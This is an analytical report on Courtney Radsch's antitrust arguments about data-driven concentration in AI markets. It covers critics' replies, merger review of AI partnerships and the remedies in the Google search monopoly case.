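# Courtney Radsch's antitrust and structural remedies for AI market concentration

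## Who Courtney Radsch is and how Radsch locates market power in AI

Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, a non-profit organisation in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against monopoly. When she took the post in June 2023, the Center was called the Center for Journalism and Liberty. The institute renamed it in May 2026, and most of her writing on AI appeared under the old name. Her earlier career was in press freedom. According to her staff page, the Open Markets Institute's *Courtney C. Radsch*, she led advocacy and communications at the Committee to Protect Journalists, worked on freedom of expression in the Arab region for UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and wrote a book on online activism in Egypt. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), she describes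 her background as "digital rights activism, human rights journalism" and her perspective as anti-monopoly. In Editor and Publisher's *Fighting for fairness*, she says the institute fights monopolies to build "stronger democracies and more equitable societies". Cheaper or better products therefore don't settle a question of competition policy for her, as they might for an economist who judges such policy by what consumers gain.

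Radsch's main claim about AI is that companies that already dominate search, social media or cloud computing are using data from those businesses to gain power over AI, and that US courts and enforcers look for that power in the wrong place.

### The AI supply chain and the law on monopoly

An AI product depends on several layers of supply. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put the chips in data centres and rent out their use. Developers then need data (text, images, code and records of what people do online), and they train a model on it by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The last layer is distribution, meaning the search engines, browsers, phones and office programs through which people reach the model. Google operates at every layer, while some companies sell at only one.

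The main US law against monopoly is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a company to monopolise a market, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff must prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it won or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. In practice this means conduct that shuts rivals out, such as paying phone makers not to install a competing product. Much of Radsch's criticism starts with the requirement that the plaintiff define the market first.

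A court that finds an antitrust violation can order structural or conduct remedies. A structural remedy changes what a company owns or how it is organised, usually by forcing it to sell part of its business (divestiture). A conduct remedy requires or forbids certain behaviour. *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that the Justice Department sought both in its case against Google's search monopoly, asking that Google sell the Chrome browser and share valuable data with rivals. A sale is hard to reverse and may break things that worked well together. A conduct order is easier for a judge to grant, but someone has to monitor compliance for years, and the company knows its own systems far better than any monitor does.

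### Layered data power

Radsch gave the diagnosis its fullest form in a working paper for a competition conference of the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, divides the data that goes into AI into four categories, according to who controls it:

- First-party data comes from a company's own products: search queries, posts, clicks, usage logs. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Microsoft on material from LinkedIn and on code from GitHub. Radsch treats this as the base on which the other advantages rest.
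- Licensed data belongs to somebody else, such as a publisher or a record label, and the AI company gets it by contract. Radsch calls it an amplifier, because it makes models better that a company has already trained on its own data.
- Scraped data comes from the open web, usually through a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. Some of it is in the public domain. Much of it is under copyright even though anyone can read it.
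- Synthetic data is the output of AI systems, which developers use to train further systems. Some developers hope that it will replace scarce human material. Radsch doubts this, since good synthetic data takes a good model, and good models have so far needed large amounts of the other three.

Any of these can give a company power along three dimensions. The first is holding the data. Radsch puts more weight on the second, which she calls governance power over data flows, the ability to decide who may have data, on what terms and for what purpose. Google trains models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service. A company can have this power without owning the data. Cloudflare, a network company that carries about a fifth of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default on its customers' sites. The third dimension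 is the feedback loop in which people's prompts and clicks become new data that the company uses to improve its AI product.

Radsch tries to distinguish her concept from similar advantages that economists have already named. Economies of scale and scope reduce the cost of each unit when a company produces more or uses the same inputs for more products. Network effects increase demand for a service as more people join it. None of these covers a company's decision whether to share data with others or let users take their data elsewhere. But her concept is closer to economies of scope than she suggests. When she writes that data from one product improves others at "relatively low marginal cost", she is describing an economy of scope. Her framework mainly adds the company's control over data flows.

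She thinks enforcers also miss that control when they examine one market at a time. An investigator who studies search will see search data improving search, while one who studies chatbots may find that Google's has a modest share and conclude that there is no monopoly to worry about. Neither will examine how data moves from one business to the other. Licensing deals also tend to escape scrutiny because they aren't mergers. A company that broke the law to win its first market may commit no new offence when it reuses the resulting data in a second, which is Radsch's main objection to the outcome of the Google search case.

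Suppose, for example, that someone asks Google how to get limescale out of a kettle. Google logs the query and the link the person clicks. This is first-party data, which rivals never see because it is generated inside Google's own service. The log helps Google rank results for the next person, and according to Radsch, search queries also inform its language models. Google then uses those models in search to write AI Overviews, the answers it places above its results. She cites an estimate that more than 60% of Google searches had one by the end of 2025. To answer the kettle question, the system can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents when the question is asked and drawing on them for the answer. It might use a page from a household magazine that Google's crawler has copied, and the magazine can't easily refuse because it needs to appear in search. Google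 also records whether the person then leaves, clicks a link or asks a follow-up question, and can use that to refine the model, the ranking and what it shows this person next time. A rival may have an equally good model at the time, but it has no record of the question or of which answer satisfied the person.

Radsch doesn't say how much that record improves Google's next model, and the strength of her argument depends on it. In this conceptual paper, she assembles examples from press reports, company statements and earlier research, but she doesn't measure any market or estimate how far a rival without Google's logs would fall behind. She also says in the introduction that the conclusion will suggest diagnostic questions for regulators, and it contains none. As it stands, the framework could help an enforcer decide which documents to demand, but it wouldn't be enough to win a Section 2 case,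 where the plaintiff has to prove power in a particular market.

### How the view changed after 2024

Radsch made a simpler argument fifteen months earlier in *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late* (2024), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. She named data, compute (processing power) and talent as the building blocks of advanced AI. She singled out data because compute and talent matter in many industries, whereas generative AI basically works by predicting from data. The advantage she described came largely from timing. The first movers had scraped the web before its owners began to object, and they also had proprietary datasets, while latecomers were finding usable data harder to get. Radsch called the result a "potentially insurmountable advantage". She gave regulators only general advice, asking them to investigate these emerging data monopolies and act swiftly,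 in the passage that appears in the Open Markets Institute's *A Year of Examining How to Prevent Big Tech ...*, a round-up of its work on AI in 2024.

A head start in scraping can fade as text goes out of date and rivals buy or collect their own. The 2026 version of Radsch's argument is harder to rebut on this point, because a company that controls the place where people use AI gets new data every day. On the smaller point of legal risk, Radsch noted in 2024 that the largest companies could afford to fight copyright suits and to indemnify customers (promise to cover their legal costs). By 2026 she was treating indemnity as part of the data advantage, because it makes business customers more willing to adopt the product, and their use produces more data.

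### The dispute over data as a barrier to entry

The most direct challenge comes from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research centre that generally favours light regulation. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, and Satya Marar think data is an ordinary business cost. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, they call a cost a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. They point to large free datasets, such as Common Crawl with its 50 billion web pages, and a growing trade in licensed ones. They also argue that additional data helps less and less. A face-recognition model trained on a representative million faces may gain little from more, and it will improve more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million of one sex or race. They add that synthetic data further reduces the need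 for real data, but accept that it copies the flaws of its source and that too much of it can degrade a model.

Their best evidence is the success of new entrants. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it launched ChatGPT, and it overtook companies that had both. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use by one count, against 14.6% for Google's Gemini. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) adds figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shrank on some benchmarks from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Abbott reasons that this gap should have held or grown if data decided which models performed best.

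This is strong evidence against the simple version of the theory, in which whoever has the most user data wins. It is weaker evidence of open competition, because by the same December count ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, together had 73.9% of use, and Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Radsch already lists OpenAI among the dominant firms, so ChatGPT's success doesn't contradict her framework. But the framework can accommodate either a Google victory, which its old data would explain, or a start-up's victory, which would put the start-up on the list. Radsch needs to say what outcome would count against the framework, but she doesn't.

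Recent practice on access to data seems to favour Radsch over Abbott and Marar, who write that anyone can scrape the public posts on which Meta trained its models. X, formerly Twitter, has restricted the use of its posts for AI training, and Reddit has begun to charge. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) describes a change from an open commons to "a network of private pipelines" that established companies can afford and newcomers may not. Abbott and Marar would reply that a licence fee is a capital cost, and that AI start-ups have raised billions. That argument holds for Anthropic, which had raised $5 billion by March 2024, but less clearly for a company of ten people. The OECD, the research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, partly agrees with both sides. It says that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead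 in model capability, but that compute, data and skills remain concentrated, and it expects the risks to competition to grow.

Whether feedback loops entrench a company probably depends on the product. Citing the economists Hagiu and Wright (2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*), Radsch reports that dominance is more likely where a product combines learning across users with learning within each user. In the first, everyone's clicks improve the service for everyone; in the second, the service learns one person's habits, so that leaving means starting again. Recommendation systems do both. The loop weakens where people use several rival services at once, or where extra data soon stops helping. By these criteria, an assistant that remembers years of someone's mail and searches should worry an enforcer more than a model trained once on public text. Radsch's framework covers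 both but doesn't rank them.

Radsch's largest concession, based on her review of public information about data deals, is that exclusivity between a content provider and an AI developer is "extraordinarily rare". She says licensed data is unlikely to decide the competition as long as that remains so. Even Reddit, her main example of preferential access, sold data to both Google and OpenAI, although for a time only Google could index Reddit for search. The concession removes a possible point of agreement with her critics, since contracts that lock rivals out of a critical input are among the few things that Abbott also wants enforcers to scrutinise.

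Radsch argues that deals can be exclusive in effect even when their terms are not, which she calls functional exclusivity. An AI company may tie a licence to its own cloud service, pay partly in credits and tools that make leaving expensive, or keep the terms secret so that publishers can't compare offers or bargain together. These practices may well hurt publishers, but it is less clear that they shut out competing AI developers. A publisher that accepts cloud credits from Microsoft can still sell the same archive to a start-up, and a rival can make an offer without knowing the price of existing deals. The cloud tie would matter most, but Radsch says only that OpenAI's deals "may have" bound publishers to Microsoft's Azure. Without exclusive licences, her argument depends mostly on first-party data and the feedback from products in use, which the companies that hold them have little reason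 to sell to a rival at any price.

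## Reviewing mergers and partnerships between AI companies

A large company can also gain influence over a smaller one by buying it or taking a stake in it. Radsch's first recommendation is that enforcers examine such deals before they produce a monopoly. She made this case in a 2025 policy brief with Max von Thun and Michelle Nie, who work on European policy at the Open Markets Institute. The institute's *AI and Market Concentration* summarises the brief, in which the three ask US, EU and UK authorities to scrutinise AI mergers and partnerships and block those that threaten competition. They think existing law is enough, citing Section 7 of the US Clayton Act, the EU Merger Regulation and the UK Enterprise Act.

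That is plausible for an ordinary takeover but much less clear for an AI partnership, in which one company invests in another, sells it computing power or licenses its data without taking it over.

### What the three merger laws cover

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Even a minority stake that gives the buyer no control can break the law, and the government can sue years after the purchase. But enforcers may not learn of a deal in time. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act makes companies report large acquisitions and wait before completing them, but it generally doesn't apply to non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google reportedly hold in Anthropic. A cloud contract or data licence that comes without shares usually isn't an acquisition, so enforcers have to rely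 on the Sherman Act, which carries a heavier burden of proof.

EU law has two gaps. The European Commission can review a deal only if one company gains control of another, and normally only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A start-up worth billions may fall below that threshold because it sells very little. The Commission used to get around the turnover rule by taking cases from member states that had no power to review the deals themselves. The EU's highest court stopped this in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail. Member states whose own law covers a deal can still refer it to the Commission.

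The UK test is looser. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which the law firm Weil describes as the ability to influence the other company's commercial policy. De facto control and legal control are higher levels, and a move from one level to the next counts as a new merger. But the CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public to send it for a full investigation, so it can't investigate influence that a company gained years ago unless that influence rises to a higher level.

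### Terms that should worry an enforcer

In Radsch's view, partnerships and licences let a company control an outside resource by contract, without buying it. An enforcer following her account would look for the features of functional exclusivity (cloud ties, payment in credits and secret terms), for broad rights over the partner's data, and for the bundling of separate products into one deal, though none of these is illegal in itself.

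The best evidence on how common such terms are comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

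The developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud services, which the FTC staff call circular spending. In return they got computing power at a discount. To varying degrees, the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue, exclusive rights and a say in some of the developers' decisions. They also got access to the developers' intellectual property, finances and data on how customers used their models. The staff pointed out that a cloud company could use this information to build products that compete with its partner's. This access is close to what Radsch means by broad data rights, although the information flows from a start-up to its investor rather than from a publisher to an AI company.

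Exclusivity matters because other companies build on top of the models. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI* summarises a workshop at which Jayesh Govindarajan of the software company Salesforce warned that tying leading models to single clouds could create closed chains of products, from the data centre up to the application. Karen Croxson of the CMA told the same workshop that her team had counted more than 90 investments involving the biggest technology firms, and that such arrangements could be "complex and opaque". The FTC study only partly fixes this, because staff anonymised or blacked out many details, and readers often can't tell which partnership contains which term.

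Reddit's data deals show that the features can appear without any investment. Radsch reports that Reddit sold Google and OpenAI a regular supply of new posts from its 50 million users, in deals of $60 million each. Both deals bundled the data with other business. Google's locked in Reddit's use of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and OpenAI became an advertising partner. Merger law would hardly help here. US enforcers can treat some exclusive licences as asset purchases, but Reddit sold the same data twice and asked Microsoft to pay for it as well. An enforcer would have to show that the cloud commitment kept other cloud companies out, which seems unlikely for a single customer of Reddit's size.

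### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI once included exclusivity, the feature that most worries Radsch. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models helped its cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The companies dropped that right in April 2026.

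Under the new terms Microsoft announced, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI.

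OpenAI has taken on other large investors. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in July 2026 that gave it about 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. But OpenAI's financial tie to Microsoft is still very large. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox or search and advertising. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes a wider shift in such partnerships from exclusivity to mutual dependence.

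Of the items on Radsch's list, cloud exclusivity has mostly ended, while preferential treatment for Azure and broad rights to OpenAI's technology remain. An enforcer could still ask whether Microsoft competes less hard against a company whose revenue it shares. That is a question about ownership, which Section 7 can cover. The $10 billion doesn't settle it, because a cloud company would also earn a lot from a large customer in which it had no stake.

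### What the reviews produced

Neither European authority decided whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition. The CMA invited comments in December 2023 and closed the case in March 2025, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It decided that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control, so there was no merger to review. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, as National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important parts of the partnership changed during the 15 months the CMA spent on what was mainly a question of jurisdiction.

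The European Commission reached a similar result in the summer of 2024. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that instead of reviewing Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, officials would ask Microsoft's rivals about the exclusivity clauses between the two companies, according to Fortune (2024). In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) said that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. She thought the investment wasn't a structural change that merited merger review as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners. But Microsoft kept its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models for almost two more years, which is hard to reconcile with this reasoning.

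The EU's turnover rule complicated the review of another Microsoft deal. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. Seven member states asked the Commission to review this as a merger, and Vestager thought such an arrangement could qualify as one. All seven withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment.

In the United States, an FTC staff report listed three things to watch, namely whether partnerships would limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers, or give cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lack. The report made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, voted to release the report but objected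 to the part listing these concerns, arguing that such a limited study couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. Ferguson became the FTC's chair days later, but the agency continued a separate, wider investigation of Microsoft. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who objected to Microsoft's cloud exclusivity, but refused to force their claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

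In March 2025, Open Markets also took its concerns about AI concentration to the White House science office, sending it proposals on AI policy (Open Markets Institute, 2025). The institute co-hosted an event where FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya spoke about the subject. Radsch and her Center commented publicly on the Justice Department's proposed remedies for Google, including those on AI investments.

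These results weaken the brief's case for relying on existing law, at least in Europe, where the laws failed on jurisdiction before anyone weighed the evidence. *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, proposes changing the EU's definition of a merger, which would address the problem more directly than asking officials to apply the present definition more boldly. Section 7 doesn't have this problem, so the brief's argument is stronger in the United States.

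Open Markets can contest an outright acquisition more easily than a partnership. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, for nearly $13 billion. The Justice Department is making inquiries. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, which is below the threshold for normal EU review. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate anyway, in a letter that Open Markets published. They fear that Nvidia will steer developers of open models towards its own chips, while Nvidia says the site will keep working with other chip makers. Open Markets and eight partners had earlier asked the Commission to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that was also below the threshold. Nvidia has challenged the EU's right to review that deal, and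 a judgment is due in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, member states may find it harder to refer similar deals to the Commission.

### Advance notice of Google's AI investments

In November 2024, the Justice Department asked the court in its case against Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, reasoning that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead that Google notify the department before making new AI investments.

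Radsch welcomed the notice rule in a statement in the Open Markets Institute's *Trump DOJ Advances Google Chrome Divestiture Remedy*. She called it a clear signal that "special vigilance" had become necessary in an extremely concentrated industry, and said it complemented the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act. The gap for non-voting shares helps explain why, since a company that buys such shares may not have to report the deal in advance. By the time an enforcer reads about it, the partners may already have exchanged engineers and technical information. With advance notice, the department could ask questions before that happens.

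The rule would be a modest gain. The department would get no new power to block a deal and would still have to win under Section 7 or another existing law. The rule would also bind only Google, whose reported investment was the smallest of the three in the FTC's study. Radsch generally prefers structural remedies, but in her statement she didn't object to the loss of the forced sale.

### Whether to intervene early

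Critics say that these investments fund the competition Radsch wants. *Antitrust and AI*, based on testimony to Congress by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes partnerships as a source of long-term "patient capital" that helps start-ups grow faster. On this view, a cloud company is unlikely to succeed in cutting other developers off from computing power, because those developers can use another cloud or newer suppliers such as CoreWeave. ACT | The App Association (2025), an industry group, adds that early rules may protect today's leaders, who can best afford to comply. Vestager partly agreed, calling AI partnerships pro-competitive in principle because they give developers resources they need.

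The brief's reply is mostly about urgency. Von Thun says this is no time for a "wait and see" approach, because concentration left alone will distort innovation and weaken democracies. That doesn't answer the point about capital, which the FTC's findings address better. If a developer must spend much of an investment on the investor's own cloud, the money is worth less to the developer than its stated amount, and other cloud providers lose a large customer. Even so, a developer that needs enormous amounts of computing power may reasonably prefer this to having no investor.

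Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI ended without an enforcer ordering it, so a critic of Radsch can fairly say that waiting worked. But the arrangement lasted through the years when many businesses first chose an AI supplier. OpenAI also had unusual bargaining power by the time the exclusivity ended, and a smaller developer might have stayed bound for longer.

An enforcer could also object to only some terms of an investment, such as exclusivity or the investor's access to its partner's customer data, while allowing the funding and discounted computing. This would address much of the critics' concern about funding, provided that the review was quick. A developer preparing to train its next model can't wait the 15 months that the CMA took. The German think tank cep proposes fast-track merger reviews for major AI partnerships, since the balance of competition can reverse several times during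 an ordinary investigation.

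## Choosing remedies for Google's search monopoly

Merger review is little help once a company has a monopoly, as Google had in search. A court must then choose remedies, and the government's case against Google gave Radsch and her Center a chance to propose some.

On 5 August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by using exclusive contracts to protect its monopolies in general search and search text advertising. His remedies decision a year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes the contracts. Browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla made Google their default search engine. Android phone makers had to install Google Search to get the Play Store, Google's app shop. Phone makers and mobile carriers that gave Google exclusivity got a share of its advertising revenue. About half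 of all US searches went through the defaults that these contracts covered, so rivals missed the queries and clicks they needed to improve. People entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, according to Mehta (2025) in *United States v. Google LLC*, an edited text of the same opinion.

An antitrust remedy should end the illegal conduct, prevent it from recurring and take away what the company gained from it, which judges call the fruits of the violation. Google accepted a ban on exclusive contracts, but the parties disagreed about nearly everything else.

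### What the Center asked for and what the court ordered

The Center wrote to the Justice Department on 19 November 2024, the day before the department filed its first proposed judgment. Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Urges DOJ* lists five requests, including the sale of major Google products and the destruction of AI models. The department's proposal included the sale of Chrome. In the Open Markets Institute's *CJL Weighs in on the DOJ's Final Proposed Remedies for Google Search*, Radsch welcomed the department's attention to AI-assisted search and said that licensing Google's search index could be "transformative" for consumers and news publishers.

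In its revised proposal of March 2025, the Justice Department still wanted Google to sell Chrome. Google would also have to sell Android if competition hadn't substantially increased after five years, unless it could show that its ownership of Android wasn't a significant cause. Radsch was pleased about Chrome, but said on the Open Markets Institute's website that she was disappointed the department hadn't sought "a more aggressive disgorgement of improperly obtained data". When the remedies hearing opened that April, she argued for a breakup in the Guardian article *Google broke the law. It's time to break up the company* (2025), dismissing the alternative as "symbolic fines or behavioral tweaks". She also wanted Google to let rivals build on its core infrastructure and to disclose how it trains its AI models.

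Mehta issued his decision on 2 September 2025.

| The Center's request | The department's proposal of March 2025 | The court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome, Android and the Play Store | Sell Chrome now and Android if competition doesn't recover; no sale of the Play Store | No sales; Google may not tie Play Store licences to Search, Chrome or Gemini |
| Address Google's use of its data monopoly in AI-assisted search | Share search data with rivals; no favouring of Google's own search through products such as Gemini | Narrower data sharing; no exclusive distribution of Gemini; no ban on self-preferencing |
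| Get publishers' consent before AI training, without retaliation | Let publishers opt out | Refused |
| Stop penalising publishers that reject Google's technical standards | A general ban on retaliation | Refused as too vague |
| Destroy models trained on data gained through the monopoly | No such demand | No such order |

The department also asked for and won remedies that aren't in the table, because they weren't among the Center's five requests. For six years, Google must supply qualified competitors with search results and search ads while they develop their own technology. It must also share parts of its search index and records of how users interact with results. A technical committee will help enforce the order. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article in a University of Chicago law review, describes this phase of the case as the most ambitious judicial intervention in a digital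 platform since the Microsoft case two decades earlier.

### What a sale would change

Google owns Chrome, so it doesn't need a contract to be the browser's default search engine. Roughly 20% of US searches reach Google through copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves, in addition to the half that the illegal contracts covered. Even a rival that won every phone and browser contract would still have to persuade Chrome users to change their default search engine.

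Android gives Google a similar advantage on phones. The Open Markets Institute told the UK regulator in its *Letter to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)* (2025) that Google pre-installs its search engine on Android phones and displays it prominently. It put Google's share of searches on Android at 95%, a figure that dates from 2016. The Play Store mattered because phone makers needed it and Google made them take Search to get it. Of the three products, the Play Store was the closest to the conduct that Mehta found illegal. It is also the one for which a conduct remedy can most easily replace a sale, by forbidding Google to link the Play Store licence to the Search licence.

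Radsch said in November 2024 that the trial had shown Google's self-dealing was "facilitated by its ownership and control of both Chrome and Android". This overstates the finding. Mehta thought Chrome's default setting narrowed rivals' access to users, but the enforcers hadn't alleged that the setting was itself exclusionary or that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition in search.

A new owner of Chrome could offer the default to another search engine or to an AI company. Tasneem Chipty, the enforcers' economist, estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market from Google to its rivals, which would help them but wouldn't end the monopoly. The new owner would also face the same choice as Apple, whose executive Eddy Cue testified that Google was still the best option for Apple's customers. If Google could pay for the default, it might buy it back from the new owner. The department's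 plan would have prevented this by banning nearly all such payments, but Mehta refused to order either the sale or the ban. Under the current order, selling Chrome might mostly move money from Google to the browser's new owner.

A payment ban has its own drawbacks. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) reports that Google provides roughly 86% of the funding for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A ban meant to open up search could therefore have weakened one of Chrome's few independent competitors. Mehta shared this concern and also thought many partners would keep Google as the default without being paid. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars in payments to Apple alone.

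The news site Semafor argued in September 2026 that if Google sold Android and the operating system were no longer free, cheap phones would become more expensive and Apple would gain. A new owner could cover some of its costs by selling the search default, but the department's plan would have barred it from selling to Google, the richest bidder.

The institute's better argument for a sale is that Google has a record of evading conduct remedies. In its letter to the UK regulator, the institute described a dispute in France over payments to news publishers. The French competition authority issued orders to Google in April 2020 and later fined it €500 million for not complying. Google made seven new commitments in 2022, and the authority fined it again in March 2024 for breaking four of them. The dispute shows how long a company can contest an order about its behaviour, although selling Chrome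 wouldn't have settled it. Similar arguments have already begun over the US order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond what the court ordered.

### Why the court refused a breakup

In 2001, the appeals court in Washington set the standard for a breakup when it threw out an order to split Microsoft in two. To prove a violation, enforcers need only show that the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping the monopoly, but for a structural remedy they need a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's market power.

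Google argued that this meant but-for causation, so the enforcers had to prove that it would have lost its dominance without the contracts. Mehta rejected this because nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed over a decade without the contracts, as Google's own economic expert said. Following the judge who reconsidered the Microsoft remedies, Mehta instead used a sliding scale, under which more drastic remedies require stronger evidence of causation.

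After two trials, the evidence was strong enough to justify the contract bans and data sharing but not divestiture, because Mehta couldn't attribute enough of Google's dominance to illegal conduct. Google had 80% of the market in 2009 and 89.2% by 2020, so it gained most of its lead before the contracts harmed competition. It also had the best search engine and had invested heavily in it, while Microsoft had been slow to move to mobile phones.

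From Radsch's point of view, this is the weakest part of Mehta's reasoning, because he accepted that the contracts had also improved Google's search engine by bringing in more data. To meet the test, enforcers therefore have to separate the effects of the contracts from those of the search engine's quality, even though the two reinforced each other. Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp write in their leading antitrust treatise, which Mehta quotes, that "any plausible doubts should be resolved against the monopolist". Mehta applied something like this principle to data sharing, where he didn't make the enforcers calculate how much of Google's data came from the illegal contracts, but he didn't apply it to Chrome. The difference is reasonable, because a court can amend a data-sharing order but can't easily undo a sale. Still, the awkward result is that a monopolist is harder to break up if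 its illegal conduct also improved its product.

Mehta had other objections to a Chrome sale that don't depend on causation. The enforcers' complaint was about Chrome's default setting, and he thought selling the whole browser went too far beyond it. They hadn't shown that the other remedies would fail without a sale. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, although the case concerned only the US market. Chrome also relies on Google's systems for signing in, storing data and protecting users from dangerous sites, and Mehta called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky". On the difficulty of separating Chrome from Google, he relied mainly on Parisa Tabriz, who ran Chrome, and Jason Nieh, a computer scientist who testified for Google. He cited no technical witness for the enforcers in that passage, only their argument that a new owner could rebuild or obtain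 what Chrome needs. An enforcer who wants a sale next time will need a detailed plan for separating the product and engineers prepared to defend it in court.

Judge Amit Mehta dealt with Android more briefly. The enforcers hadn't made the allegation about ownership, and they hadn't explained how a future sale of Android would promote competition in search.

### Deleting models

The Center's most radical request was that Google destroy algorithms or AI models trained on data it had obtained through its monopoly. There is a consumer protection precedent from 2021, when the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos after accusing it of misleading those users. But that was a settlement with a small company, so no judge had to decide whether the remedy was justified, and it was fairly clear which photos were at issue.

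Antitrust law gives the request some support. Mehta treated the extra user data that Google got through its contracts as a fruit of the violation. He also rejected Google's argument that enforcers must measure exactly how much of the data came from illegal conduct. Both rulings help with the first step of a deletion case, but an enforcer would still have several things to prove.

Suppose someone typed the question about limescale into an iPhone in 2019. Google was the default because of an illegal contract, but that person might have chosen Google anyway. The enforcer would need evidence of how many such queries Google would have lost under lawful contracts. It would then have to check Google's training records to see which models used those search logs. If Google had also used one model to produce training data for another, the enforcer would have to trace the data through several generations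 of models. Finally, it would have to show that the logs made a real difference to the model. Training blends all the data into the same set of numbers, so Google couldn't remove only what came from the logs. It would have to retrain the model without them, or destroy it along with everything it had learned from lawful sources.

A court would probably demand strong evidence before ordering Google to destroy one of its main models. In the Microsoft case, judges treated a proposal to make the company publish Internet Explorer's source code as a structural remedy, and rejected it for lack of a sufficient causal link. Destroying the model would be at least as drastic as publishing that code.

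The Center's request is even harder to justify for web pages. The Center said Google built its data monopoly partly on copyrighted and private material, but the search case didn't establish that Google had broken copyright or privacy law. Mehta also found that the proposed protections for publishers were unrelated to the illegal contracts. Search logs are therefore a much better target for disgorgement than news articles, at least in this case.

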